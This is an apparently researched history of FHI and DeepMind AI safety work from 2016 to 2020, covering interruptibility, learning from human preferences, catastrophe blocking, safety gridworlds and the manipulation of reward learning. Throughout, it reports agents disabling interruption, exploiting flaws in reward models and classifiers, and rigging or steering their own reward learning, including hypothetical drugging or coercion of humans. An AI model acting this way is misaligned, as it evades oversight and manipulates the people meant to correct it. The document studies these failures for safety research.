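The warehouse problem can still arise in training. If developers stop an agent partway through a task and score the attempt as a failure, a method that maximises the score will favour policies that avoid the stop, just as the robot learned to stay indoors.

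## Shared posts, seminars and the turn to experiments, 2016 to 2018

When the paper on interruptible agents came out in June 2016, Orseau told the University of Oxford there was "no doubt" that FHI and DeepMind would work together again. They did, but over the next two years they shared people and seminars more often than papers. In the same period, DeepMind's safety researchers turned from proofs to experiments with neural networks, mostly without FHI. They ran the best known of these experiments with OpenAI, an American AI laboratory founded in 2015. Jan Leike took part in nearly all of this work.

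### Leike's move from theory to experiment

Leike became interested in the safety of general AI around 2012, while studying for a master's degree in Germany. As he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), nobody knew at the time how such an AI would be built, so he wanted a subject general enough to stay relevant. He chose Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, and went to Canberra to do a doctorate on it.

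Leike concluded from one of his results that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense. The agent gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe, but a program's length depends on the programming language. In a badly chosen language, one of the "simplest" environments might be one where any departure from routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would then keep to its routine and never collect the evidence that it is in a different environment.

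*Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes an agent without this defect. Thompson sampling picks environments in proportion to their probability, so the agent acts on one with a probability of one in ten about one time in ten, even if doing so looks unpromising. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy shrinks to zero over time. The proof covers environments that involve chance, hide information from the agent or allow mistakes it cannot undo. The two policies are compared from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard by doing as well as possible within the trap. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step also goes to zero. Leike said that nobody can put a bound on how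 long the learning will take in a setting this general.

The paper won the best student paper prize at the conference where Armstrong and Orseau presented theirs. Leike had written it as Hutter's student in Canberra. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists Lattimore at the University of Alberta, Orseau at DeepMind and Hutter at the Australian National University.

In the summer of 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced that it had hired Leike as a Machine Learning Research Fellow. He stayed about six months before moving to DeepMind, he said in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). DeepMind was just building up its technical safety team, and all three of the company's founders interviewed him. He remained a research associate at FHI, a position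 people could hold while working elsewhere.

He had gone to FHI to concentrate on theory, and he left because he had changed his mind. He told Wiblin that few people had tried experimental work on AI safety and that he found it easier to make progress that way. In 2019 he added that two of DeepMind's results had persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, was "going somewhere". These were DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016.

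The theory he had trained in barely covered such systems. The convergence proofs that Orseau and Armstrong relied on apply to agents that keep a table of values. The guarantees fail once an agent estimates values for situations it has not encountered, as any neural network does. Leike said there are examples with only two states in which even a simple linear estimate breaks down completely. Many able people had long tried to improve the theory, whereas anyone could test an existing agent.

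In the 2019 interview he also argued that safety researchers should work inside the project that builds general AI, because he doubted that theorists could hand over an algorithmic change that would make everything go well. He had been at DeepMind for three years by then and may have acquired this view there. But his papers did change, from almost all mathematics until late 2016 to mostly experiments from 2017.

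### Seminars, associates and advisers

By the end of 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting weekly. They also ran a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At the latest seminar at that point, Orseau gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans, a research fellow at FHI, led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this proposal from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward function without initially knowing what it is.

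The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) wrote in its update for the first quarter of 2017 that the monthly seminars were continuing, but did not mention the weekly meetings. That autumn the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, was taking part in a series of seminars with DeepMind. Drexler was working on a set of documents that recast the problem of AI safety, and he planned to present them at DeepMind in the last quarter of the year. In its update for that quarter, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) did not mention the presentation, but reported that Evans and Leike had both presented work at a December workshop on aligned AI in California.

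Leike also kept visiting. Sandberg prints a photograph of him discussing AI safety with five others in FHI's Petrov Room on 20 January 2018. That was a Saturday, so this was probably not a regular seminar.

There is little evidence about the seminars, and nearly all of it comes from FHI, which also used its updates to invite donations. Leike told Wiblin that DeepMind's safety team collaborated with FHI, which supports the institute's account, but Leike belonged to both groups. The updates don't include attendance figures or the dates of the first and last seminars. The seminars certainly took place, and were frequent for some months, but it is hard to tell whether they changed what anyone at DeepMind worked on.

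The title of research associate is weak evidence too. Paul Christiano, a young theorist of AI safety, was also an FHI research associate when he joined OpenAI as an intern in 2016. Leike's affiliation, however, involved real work. By mid-2017 he was writing a paper with Armstrong on learning human values, and Armstrong was also collaborating with others at DeepMind.

Two of FHI's philosophers had some kind of advisory tie to DeepMind. FHI's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) reports that Toby Ord, who was then writing a book on existential risk, "continues his collaboration with DeepMind on AI safety". The author's note on Google Play's *Toby Ord* page lists DeepMind, the World Bank and the World Health Organisation among the organisations he has advised. Neither source explains what he did for DeepMind.

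Bostrom's role is better documented. On 3 October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on the effects of AI on society. Legassick and Harding (2017) said in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that independent Fellows would advise it, and Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* named Bostrom as one of them. Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit*, which relied on a Wired report, gave the number of Fellows as six. DeepMind did not pay them, and they signed no non-disclosure agreements, so Bostrom remained free to criticise the company. However, the unit covered a wider range of subjects than the technical safety team, and being a Fellow gave him no say over Leike and Orseau's work.

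### Paying to see a reward

Leike's move led to one small experimental paper that can be credited to both institutions, *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*. He, Evans, David Krueger and John Salvatier presented it in December 2016 at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Evans, who was on FHI's staff, led the work. Leike was moving from FHI to DeepMind or had just arrived. Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal, was an outside consultant to FHI, and Salvatier regularly co-wrote papers with Evans.

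If a person has to judge each step to supply the reward, every step takes up that person's time. Krueger and colleagues therefore studied an agent that receives rewards but sees them only when it accepts a penalty, and asked when seeing a reward is worth the penalty.

Suppose an agent has 100 turns left and can choose between two tasks. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second, which the agent has never tried, gives either 0.9 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. Its expected reward is 0.45, so an agent that cannot see rewards should stay with the first task, for a total of 50. If the agent tries the second task once and gives up some reward to see the result, it can expect 0.45 from that turn. It can then choose the better task for the other 99 turns, for an expected reward of 0.7 per turn. The expected total is 69.75 before subtracting what it gave up, so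 the agent should give up at most 19.75 to see the result. With only two turns left, it should give up at most 0.15.

In realistic problems rewards vary by chance, so the agent learns little from observing a reward once. It has to weigh every possible sequence of future observations, and the exact calculation becomes intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly between a few options. Krueger and colleagues proposed several rules of thumb and tested them on repeated choices of this kind and on small problems whose states can be listed in a table. They did not use neural networks or human judges.

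### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Six months later, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained neural networks on the judgements of real people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) has six authors. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, while Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei did their work on the paper at OpenAI. The title page does not mention FHI, although Leike was still a research associate there and Christiano had been one the year before.

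Christiano and colleagues wanted to train an agent to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better, or that they are about equal. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these answers to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. All three processes run at the same time, so the person keeps judging new behaviour as the agent changes.

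The predictor converts rewards into a forecast of the person's choice. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, then:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the forecast is about a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of any single careless answer. They trained several predictors and asked people mainly about pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed.

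To measure how well this works, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program that knew the reward answered the comparisons, and 700 answers were enough for an agent to perform nearly as well as one that saw the true reward. Human answers ranged from as useful as the program's to about half as useful. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the agents did slightly better than those that saw the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

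Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people made about 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns slowly from the score. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

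In the best-remembered demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of video clips, which took a person less than an hour. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that it is very hard to write a reward function for a backflip by hand, but easy to tell which of two clips looks more like one.

He also described how the method fails. If people stop giving answers while the agent keeps learning, the agent reaches situations the predictor has never seen. The predictor still makes confident predictions, and the agent learns strange behaviour that the predictor happens to score highly. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. In the simplest cases, the remedy was for people to keep giving answers, which brings back the cost that Krueger and colleagues had studied.

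### Blocking an agent's mistakes

FHI's safety researchers were working on a different use of human judgement. A learning agent has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is unacceptable if one of them could injure somebody. Evans first developed a general framework for human intervention in reinforcement learning with David Abel of Brown University, a former FHI intern, and two others. Slides for a talk in January 2017, Evans (2017), *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, outline a practical scheme. A person watches the agent, blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect, and gives the agent a large penalty for trying. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, learns from these decisions which actions to block and takes over from the person when it is good enough. Evans already listed two problems with the scheme, efficiency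 and "robust generalization".

*Trial without Error* followed in July. According to FHI's second-quarter update, William Saunders and Girish Sastry joined Evans as interns to help with the research and engineering. The fourth author was Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford, and no one at DeepMind was an author. In another set of slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans also lists Vlad Firoiu, a collaborator with ties to MIT and DeepMind, but Firoiu was not an author of this paper.

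Saunders and colleagues tried the scheme on three Atari games, with a person overseeing the agent for about four hours. They had to define a catastrophe for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless but easy to recognise. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, which agents learn to do because replaying the level earns more points than moving on.

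In Pong and Space Invaders the scheme prevented every catastrophe and did not slow the agent's learning. Saunders and colleagues compared this with an agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. That agent kept causing them because, after avoiding them for a while, it no longer met any examples and its network gradually lost what it had learned. A blocker that stays in place can still prevent catastrophes when this happens.

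Road Runner was harder because the player can lose a life in many ways. The scheme cut deaths from about one in every 200 frames to about one in every 10,000, which would still be far too many if a death stood for a real injury. The agent had found situations in which the classifier failed to detect the danger. It did not need to know anything about the classifier to find them, because it tried many actions and received a penalty for those that were blocked and points for those that were not.

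The other obstacle was the amount of human work. If a classifier needs 1,000 examples of near-catastrophes and they occur once in every 10,000 steps, somebody has to watch ten million steps, which at one second each takes nearly four months without a break. Rarer catastrophes take longer to collect, so the scheme requires the most work where a designer would most want to use it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to more demanding environments, and suggested ways to reduce the labour.

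Both this experiment and the one by DeepMind and OpenAI replaced most of a person's judgements with a neural network's imitation of them, and both agents found cases where the imitation was wrong. The groups attended the same conferences and were in regular contact, but each could have discovered the problem alone, since anyone who trained an agent against such an imitation would have run into it.

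### AI Safety Gridworlds

In November 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds* presented DeepMind's set of tests for such failures. Leike wrote it with Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Orseau and Legg. All eight worked at DeepMind, and Everitt was also at the Australian National University. Leike's associate post was again the only formal link with FHI.

Each test is a small grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent normally loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each test also has a second, hidden score, the performance function, which measures what the designers want. In some tests the two scores agree, and the agent has to learn safely or cope with a change in its environment. In the others they differ, so an agent can earn a high reward by doing the wrong thing. In one of these, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes,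 and its reward depends on how many look watered to it. If it steps on a certain square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato appears watered.

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN and learns off-policy, as Q-learning does. A2C learns on-policy and adjusts its policy directly. Neither agent solved the problems satisfactorily. Where the reward differed from the score for what the designers wanted, both agents generally pursued the reward at the expense of that score.

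The test of interruptibility was an exception for one of them. The shortest path to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. Pressing it takes a few extra steps but ensures that the agent can reach the goal, so it brings more reward on average. The designers want the agent to take the shortest path and not press the button.

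A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow ignored it and walked straight towards the goal, as Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning would suggest. To check this explanation, Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update rule with Sarsa's, and found that the altered Rainbow also pressed the button.

This is the clearest case in these years of FHI's theory shaping an experiment at DeepMind. Orseau worked on both papers, which gave the theory a direct route to the experiment. The result went slightly beyond the theory, because the 2016 proofs covered tabular methods and Rainbow uses a neural network. But it came from one very small environment with one kind of interruption. A2C's failure was another reason for caution, because its way of learning was closer to the policy search that Orseau and Armstrong had called doubtful.

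DeepMind released the code, so other researchers could run the tests themselves. In a notice titled *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the University of Cambridge announced a session of a seminar series on safe AI, with a demonstration of the environments and a debate about whether they were reasonable tests.

### The reward-modelling agenda

A year later, in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, published in November 2018, Leike and his colleagues set out where they thought the work with human preferences should lead. Leike, Everitt, Martic, Vishal Maini and Legg wrote it at DeepMind with Krueger, an intern there who still belonged to his institute in Montreal. Krueger had also worked with Leike through FHI, on the cost of rewards.

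Their subject was what they called the agent alignment problem, or how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They proposed learning a reward model from the user's feedback and training the agent on it, as in the 2017 experiments, and then extending this method to tasks too complicated for the user to judge alone. The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. As Leike told the Future of Life Institute, he could recognise a backflip without being able to do one. An agent that only imitated people could not do better than they do, but an agent trained on their judgments might find something like AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which no human player would have made.

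For harder tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train simpler agents to help them judge more capable ones. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the user might not have time to read every draft. One assistant could summarise the plot, another check the grammar, and another follow how a character develops. The user would train each assistant by the same method, with help from even simpler assistants if necessary. The approach works only if judging the result remains easier than doing the task at every level and errors do not build up from one level to the next. The researchers did not show that either condition holds.

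They did discuss at length how an agent might exploit its reward model, and Leike gave an example from the Atari game Hero, where shooting a spider earns points. An agent learned to stand next to the spider, start to fire and then turn around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave it credit because the shot looked as if it was about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this. People who saw the behavior could correct the model, but on a more complicated task they might not be able to see it.

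Learning from human preferences became one of the standard methods for training language models. People compare a model's answers instead of clips of a robot, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT. The Foresight Institute's short biography *Jan Leike* says that he prototyped the method at DeepMind and worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT after he left for OpenAI. Leike had spent six months at FHI before this, but he went there to do theory, and the method came from the work he began when he gave up theory.

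## How an agent can manipulate the learning of its own reward function, 2016 to 2020

In the experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI, agents found mistakes in a learned reward model and exploited them. An agent that can affect what people tell it can also score well by steering the learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Leike wrote a first paper on this problem in 2016, and in 2020 they published a fuller theory with Orseau and Legg.

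### From a workshop paper to a theory

An undated forum post, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, describes a very simple version of the problem. An agent does not know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it considers both equally likely. It can find out by asking somebody. A hundred people named Harry would answer "cake", and one person named Gertrude would answer "death". If the agent treats the first answer it gets as final, it does best by looking for Gertrude, because deaths are easier to cause than cakes are to bake.

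Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, attributed such manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that acts on its current values has a reason to interfere with learning the values that will replace them. He also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids this conflict, which resembles his earlier work on utility indifference.

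*Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Armstrong and Leike, appeared at a NIPS workshop in December 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Usually a program infers the function first, and an agent then trains on it. According to Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Armstrong and Leike studied the incentives of an agent that does both at once, and discussed ways to make it less inclined to manipulate what it learns.

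Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, disputed that a sensible designer would build such an agent in September 2016 comments under Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The usual approach, he wrote, takes a person's preferences as fixed before the agent does anything. The agent starts with probabilities for what those preferences might be and a model of how they affect what the person says, and it updates on what it hears. If it forced somebody to say "death", it would learn nothing, because it would know it had caused them to say it. If it did not recognise its own influence on people's words, it would have no reason to exert that influence. Christiano could not construct any agent of this kind that manipulated people.

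Another commenter, jessicata, gave a similar example with numbers. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't, and what they say afterwards will be correct 80% of the time whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the heroin is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average and provides no extra information, so the agent doesn't do it.

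Armstrong replied that most proposals for learning values broke Christiano's assumption, and that he had seen no decent one that kept to it. He also thought that a bad model of people could bring the problem back. For example, if an agent that assumes people are perfectly rational threatens someone with a gun and demands that they report being maximally happy, it would conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

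Christiano's argument is sound for the agents he described, and his condition that preferences be fixed in advance is close to uninfluenceable learning as defined in the 2020 paper. But a designer must supply the model that connects preferences to behaviour, and nobody had a good one. A simpler agent that just accepts what people tell it has no such protection.

Armstrong kept working on the theory between the two papers. In his post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, he calls a learning process "biased" if the agent can shift the expected outcome of that process through its choice of policy, and he promises proofs in a forthcoming paper. The references in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) include *Agents manipulating their own learning process* by Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, probably an earlier draft of the 2020 paper.

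### The child and the two parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child undecided between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts the reward function that matches the answer, R_B for "banker" or R_D for "doctor". Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under R_B and only 1 under R_D.

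A reward function here assigns a number to a complete history, which is everything the agent did and observed. A reward-learning process is a rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability for each candidate reward function. The child has only four possible histories, since it can ask either parent and hear either answer. Whichever parent it asks, the probability of R_B is 1 if the answer is "banker" and 0 if the answer is "doctor".

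This is a very broad use of the word "learning", since even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it has a learning process in this sense. The definitions that follow identify the processes that deserve to be called learning.

To find out whether an agent can push the outcome in some direction, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the reward function that it should expect to end up with if it follows a given policy:

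expected reward function = sum over all complete histories of (probability of the history under the policy) × (average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after that history)

A process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, no matter when the agent starts following it, and riggable otherwise.

Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule that assigns probabilities to the reward functions in each possible environment, without any reference to what the agent does. The agent's own probabilities must then come entirely from its beliefs about which environment it is in:

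probability of R after a history = sum over all environments of (probability of R in that environment) × (probability of that environment after the history)

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand.

| The child's beliefs | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
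| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first set of beliefs, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. Under the third, the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask, rather than learning a fact, and it will choose the mother.

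The second case is less obvious because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot favour banking. But suppose some rule assigned a career to each environment. If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B without knowing what the father would have said, so the rule must assign R_B even to the environment where he would have said "doctor". If the child hears "doctor" from the father instead, it is certain of R_D, so the rule must assign R_D to that same environment. No rule can do both, so the process is influenceable.

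### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent investigating a fixed fact can choose how to investigate, but it cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the parents favour medicine, the probabilities it might assign after any honest enquiry must still average 30%.

The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The agent makes the same predictions about what it will observe, and its best behaviour is the same too. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, and the reward functions in it can be odd. For the child whose parents answer independently, it assigns these:

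- Both parents would say "banker": 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D
- Both would say "doctor": 1.5 × R_D − 0.5 × R_B
- They would disagree: 0.5 × R_B + 0.5 × R_D

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to name either career, so the child averages the first and third lines and gets R_B. The calculation is correct, but one of the rewards, one and a half times banking minus half of medicine, doesn't match what either parent recommended.

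In an April 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong gave a more natural version, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as before, but now the ghost's opinion is a single fact to discover.

He also pointed out that a process that is unriggable but influenceable is fragile, because it depends on the child thinking the two ways the parents could disagree are equally likely. If the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is a 90% chance she will say "banker", while the father remains at 50%, the child can raise its chance of a banking career by asking her, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, since it would change what the child expects from both parents equally.

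### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to do worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child loses 1 point under both reward functions by asking the mother now.

| | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
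| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Asking the father is better by 1 point whichever function is correct. But the child judges each choice by the function that choice leads to. It therefore compares 9 points for asking the mother with 1 point for asking the father, and asks the mother. It would do the same at any penalty below 9 for asking her.

A reader of Armstrong's post on unbiased learning gave a less abstract example. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent learns a reward function that gives −1 for heroin and 1 for asking. Asking scores 2 points higher under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin without asking because it earns 5 that way and would earn only 1 by asking.

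Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does it if its learning process is unriggable, and that every riggable process either leads to it already or would after one relabelling. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others and leaves the rest of the process alone, so the same answers still select the corresponding candidates.

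The proof constructs the replacement reward functions. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. After the relabelling, the function that results from choosing a gives a reward of 1 for a and 2 for a′, while the function that results from choosing a′ gives −1 for a and 0 for a′. The agent chooses a because it receives 1 instead of 0, even though a′ is better by 1 under both functions.

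The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that the structure of a riggable system's learning does not rule out the system harming itself. It does not show that a particular system will do so with the rewards it actually has. In the original example without the penalty, for example, the child manipulates its career choice but gives up nothing under either reward function.

### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

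In another example from the paper, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss determines both its side and its goal. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the point if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides.

The process is unriggable because the agent still has an even chance of each goal after the swap. But an agent that swaps will play white when it wants white to fail, and black when it wants white to win. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps, and people who set out to train a chess player would get one that deliberately loses every game.

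An unriggable process also lets an agent choose its preferences at random. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an undated post in the same line of work, describes agents that do this when real learning is slow or incomplete. If the child remains undecided, it values each outcome half by R_B and half by R_D, so its best option is banking, which is worth 5. If it tosses a coin and treats the result as its parents' answer, it gets 10 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 5.5. The toss is unriggable because it favours neither career, but its result does not depend on what the parents think.

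Even the stronger condition does not rule out bad behaviour. By the partial converse, the chess agent's process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same best behaviour, so an agent using that equivalent would also throw its games. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, raised a similar worry with the example of a student who manipulates a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while keeping the overall mix of deadlines the same. Shah thought this would satisfy the unriggable condition and probably the uninfluenceable one too, depending on the details.

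A commenter on Armstrong's plain-language account, *Learning and manipulating learning*, went further and called the mathematical route most likely a dead end. Suppose a candidate reward function counts how often the human teacher smiles, and the agent cannot affect the probability of ending up with that function. The learning process is then unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher into smiling.

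The objection is correct but concerns a different failure. The two conditions govern how an agent learns its reward function, and the smiling agent learned a bad one without manipulating the process. A designer would need both a learning process the agent cannot manipulate and candidate reward functions that are safe to maximise. The commenter wanted a model that separates the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment, so that a designer could rule out any reason for the agent to interfere with that mind.

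### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a four-by-three grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and an agent that visits neither gives each function a weight of one half.

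The researchers compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the right career is always the one the mother would recommend if asked. They scored both agents against her opinion and ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the agents believe | Standard agent | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
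| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either way | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case both agents can predict the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent acts on the prediction and walks straight to the money. The standard agent gets the full 10 for the money only after hearing the answer, so it walks to the mother and back, which takes five moves instead of one. It sacrifices a small amount of reward with certainty, since the direct route is better by 0.4 under both reward functions.

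In the second case, the standard agent could also predict the answer, so it does not ask. Without asking, it values getting the money at 4.9, which is half of 10, less 0.1 for the move. Asking the father would commit it to the stethoscope, for a reward of 0.7. Judged by the parents' actual opinion, the money is worth nothing, and the agent only loses the 0.1 for the move.

Armstrong's plain-language account gives another example of an agent that prefers not to know. An AI must ask two guards, one of whom lies, whether people want cake or death, and it may accept an answer only when it is 99% sure which guard is truthful. It is already 98% sure and expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but death is easier to provide, so it gains by never asking another question. If it is powerful enough, it can meanwhile take control of the truthful guard and make him say "death".

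In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It gets 9.7 if the parents agree on banking and 0.7 if they agree on medicine. When they disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and loses 0.3, so its average is 2.45. The average is this low because the researchers chose to count only the mother's opinion. If they had counted only the father's, the agent would have averaged the full 5.2. The result shows that an agent will consult whichever source is easiest to reach, which is a fault only if somebody had a reason to prefer the other source.

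The agents used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible four years earlier. It gave no protection here, because the agents' actions affected the reward function itself and the algorithm learned which actions led to high rewards. The agents also had a lot of help, since there were only 36 combinations of location and belief, and the researchers built in the rule by which an answer changes the agent's goal. The experiment shows the best policy under such a rule and that a standard algorithm finds it, but it is not evidence of how easily an agent would discover manipulation in a complicated world.

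### The counterfactual remedy and its price

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own message, because that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been written. In general, the designer picks a default policy, such as "go straight to the mother", and defines the correct reward function as the one that the original process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. The agent may then act differently, but its actions no longer affect which reward function is correct. It has to work out what would have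 happened under the default policy, which is easy in a grid of twelve squares but could be very hard elsewhere.

The reader who proposed the heroin example suggested a simpler design, in which the agent chooses each action by its current estimate of the reward function and updates the estimate only after seeing the result. The reader thought the agents in the 2017 human-preferences paper worked this way. The design works in the heroin case, since asking is worth 2 points more on any mixture of the two functions. Armstrong answered that the current estimate also depends on the agent's earlier actions, which is true but does not give the agent a reason to shift the estimate. A better objection is that such an agent has no reason to learn. In the gridworld it would value the money at half of 10 and walk straight to it, whatever its parents might have said.

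Shah thought the problem came from training the actor but not the rule by which it updates. He imagined a robot that infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are easier to grip, so the robot throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. Shah suggested training both parts together, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot gains by finding out what the person really wants. This is close to what Christiano had argued in 2016 and has the same weakness. Shah acknowledged that bad things can still happen if the designer gets the initial probabilities or the update rule wrong.

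All these remedies require the designer to get something right in advance, which Armstrong and colleagues concede is a serious limitation. They write that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent's actions affect what people see, and what people see affects the changes they make. To make a process unriggable, designers must therefore do much of the work rigorously before the agent starts. Even the instruction "ask a parent" would need exact definitions of "asking" and "parent", which the researchers left for others.

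The result is awkward for the rest of the safety work at FHI and DeepMind because corrigibility and the practice of having people keep answering questions during training both depend on people being able to change the agent's goal later. By the 2020 paper's standard, that ability almost certainly makes the learning riggable. Armstrong and colleagues suggested looking for compromises that would be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but did not offer one.

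### How far this applies to training from human feedback

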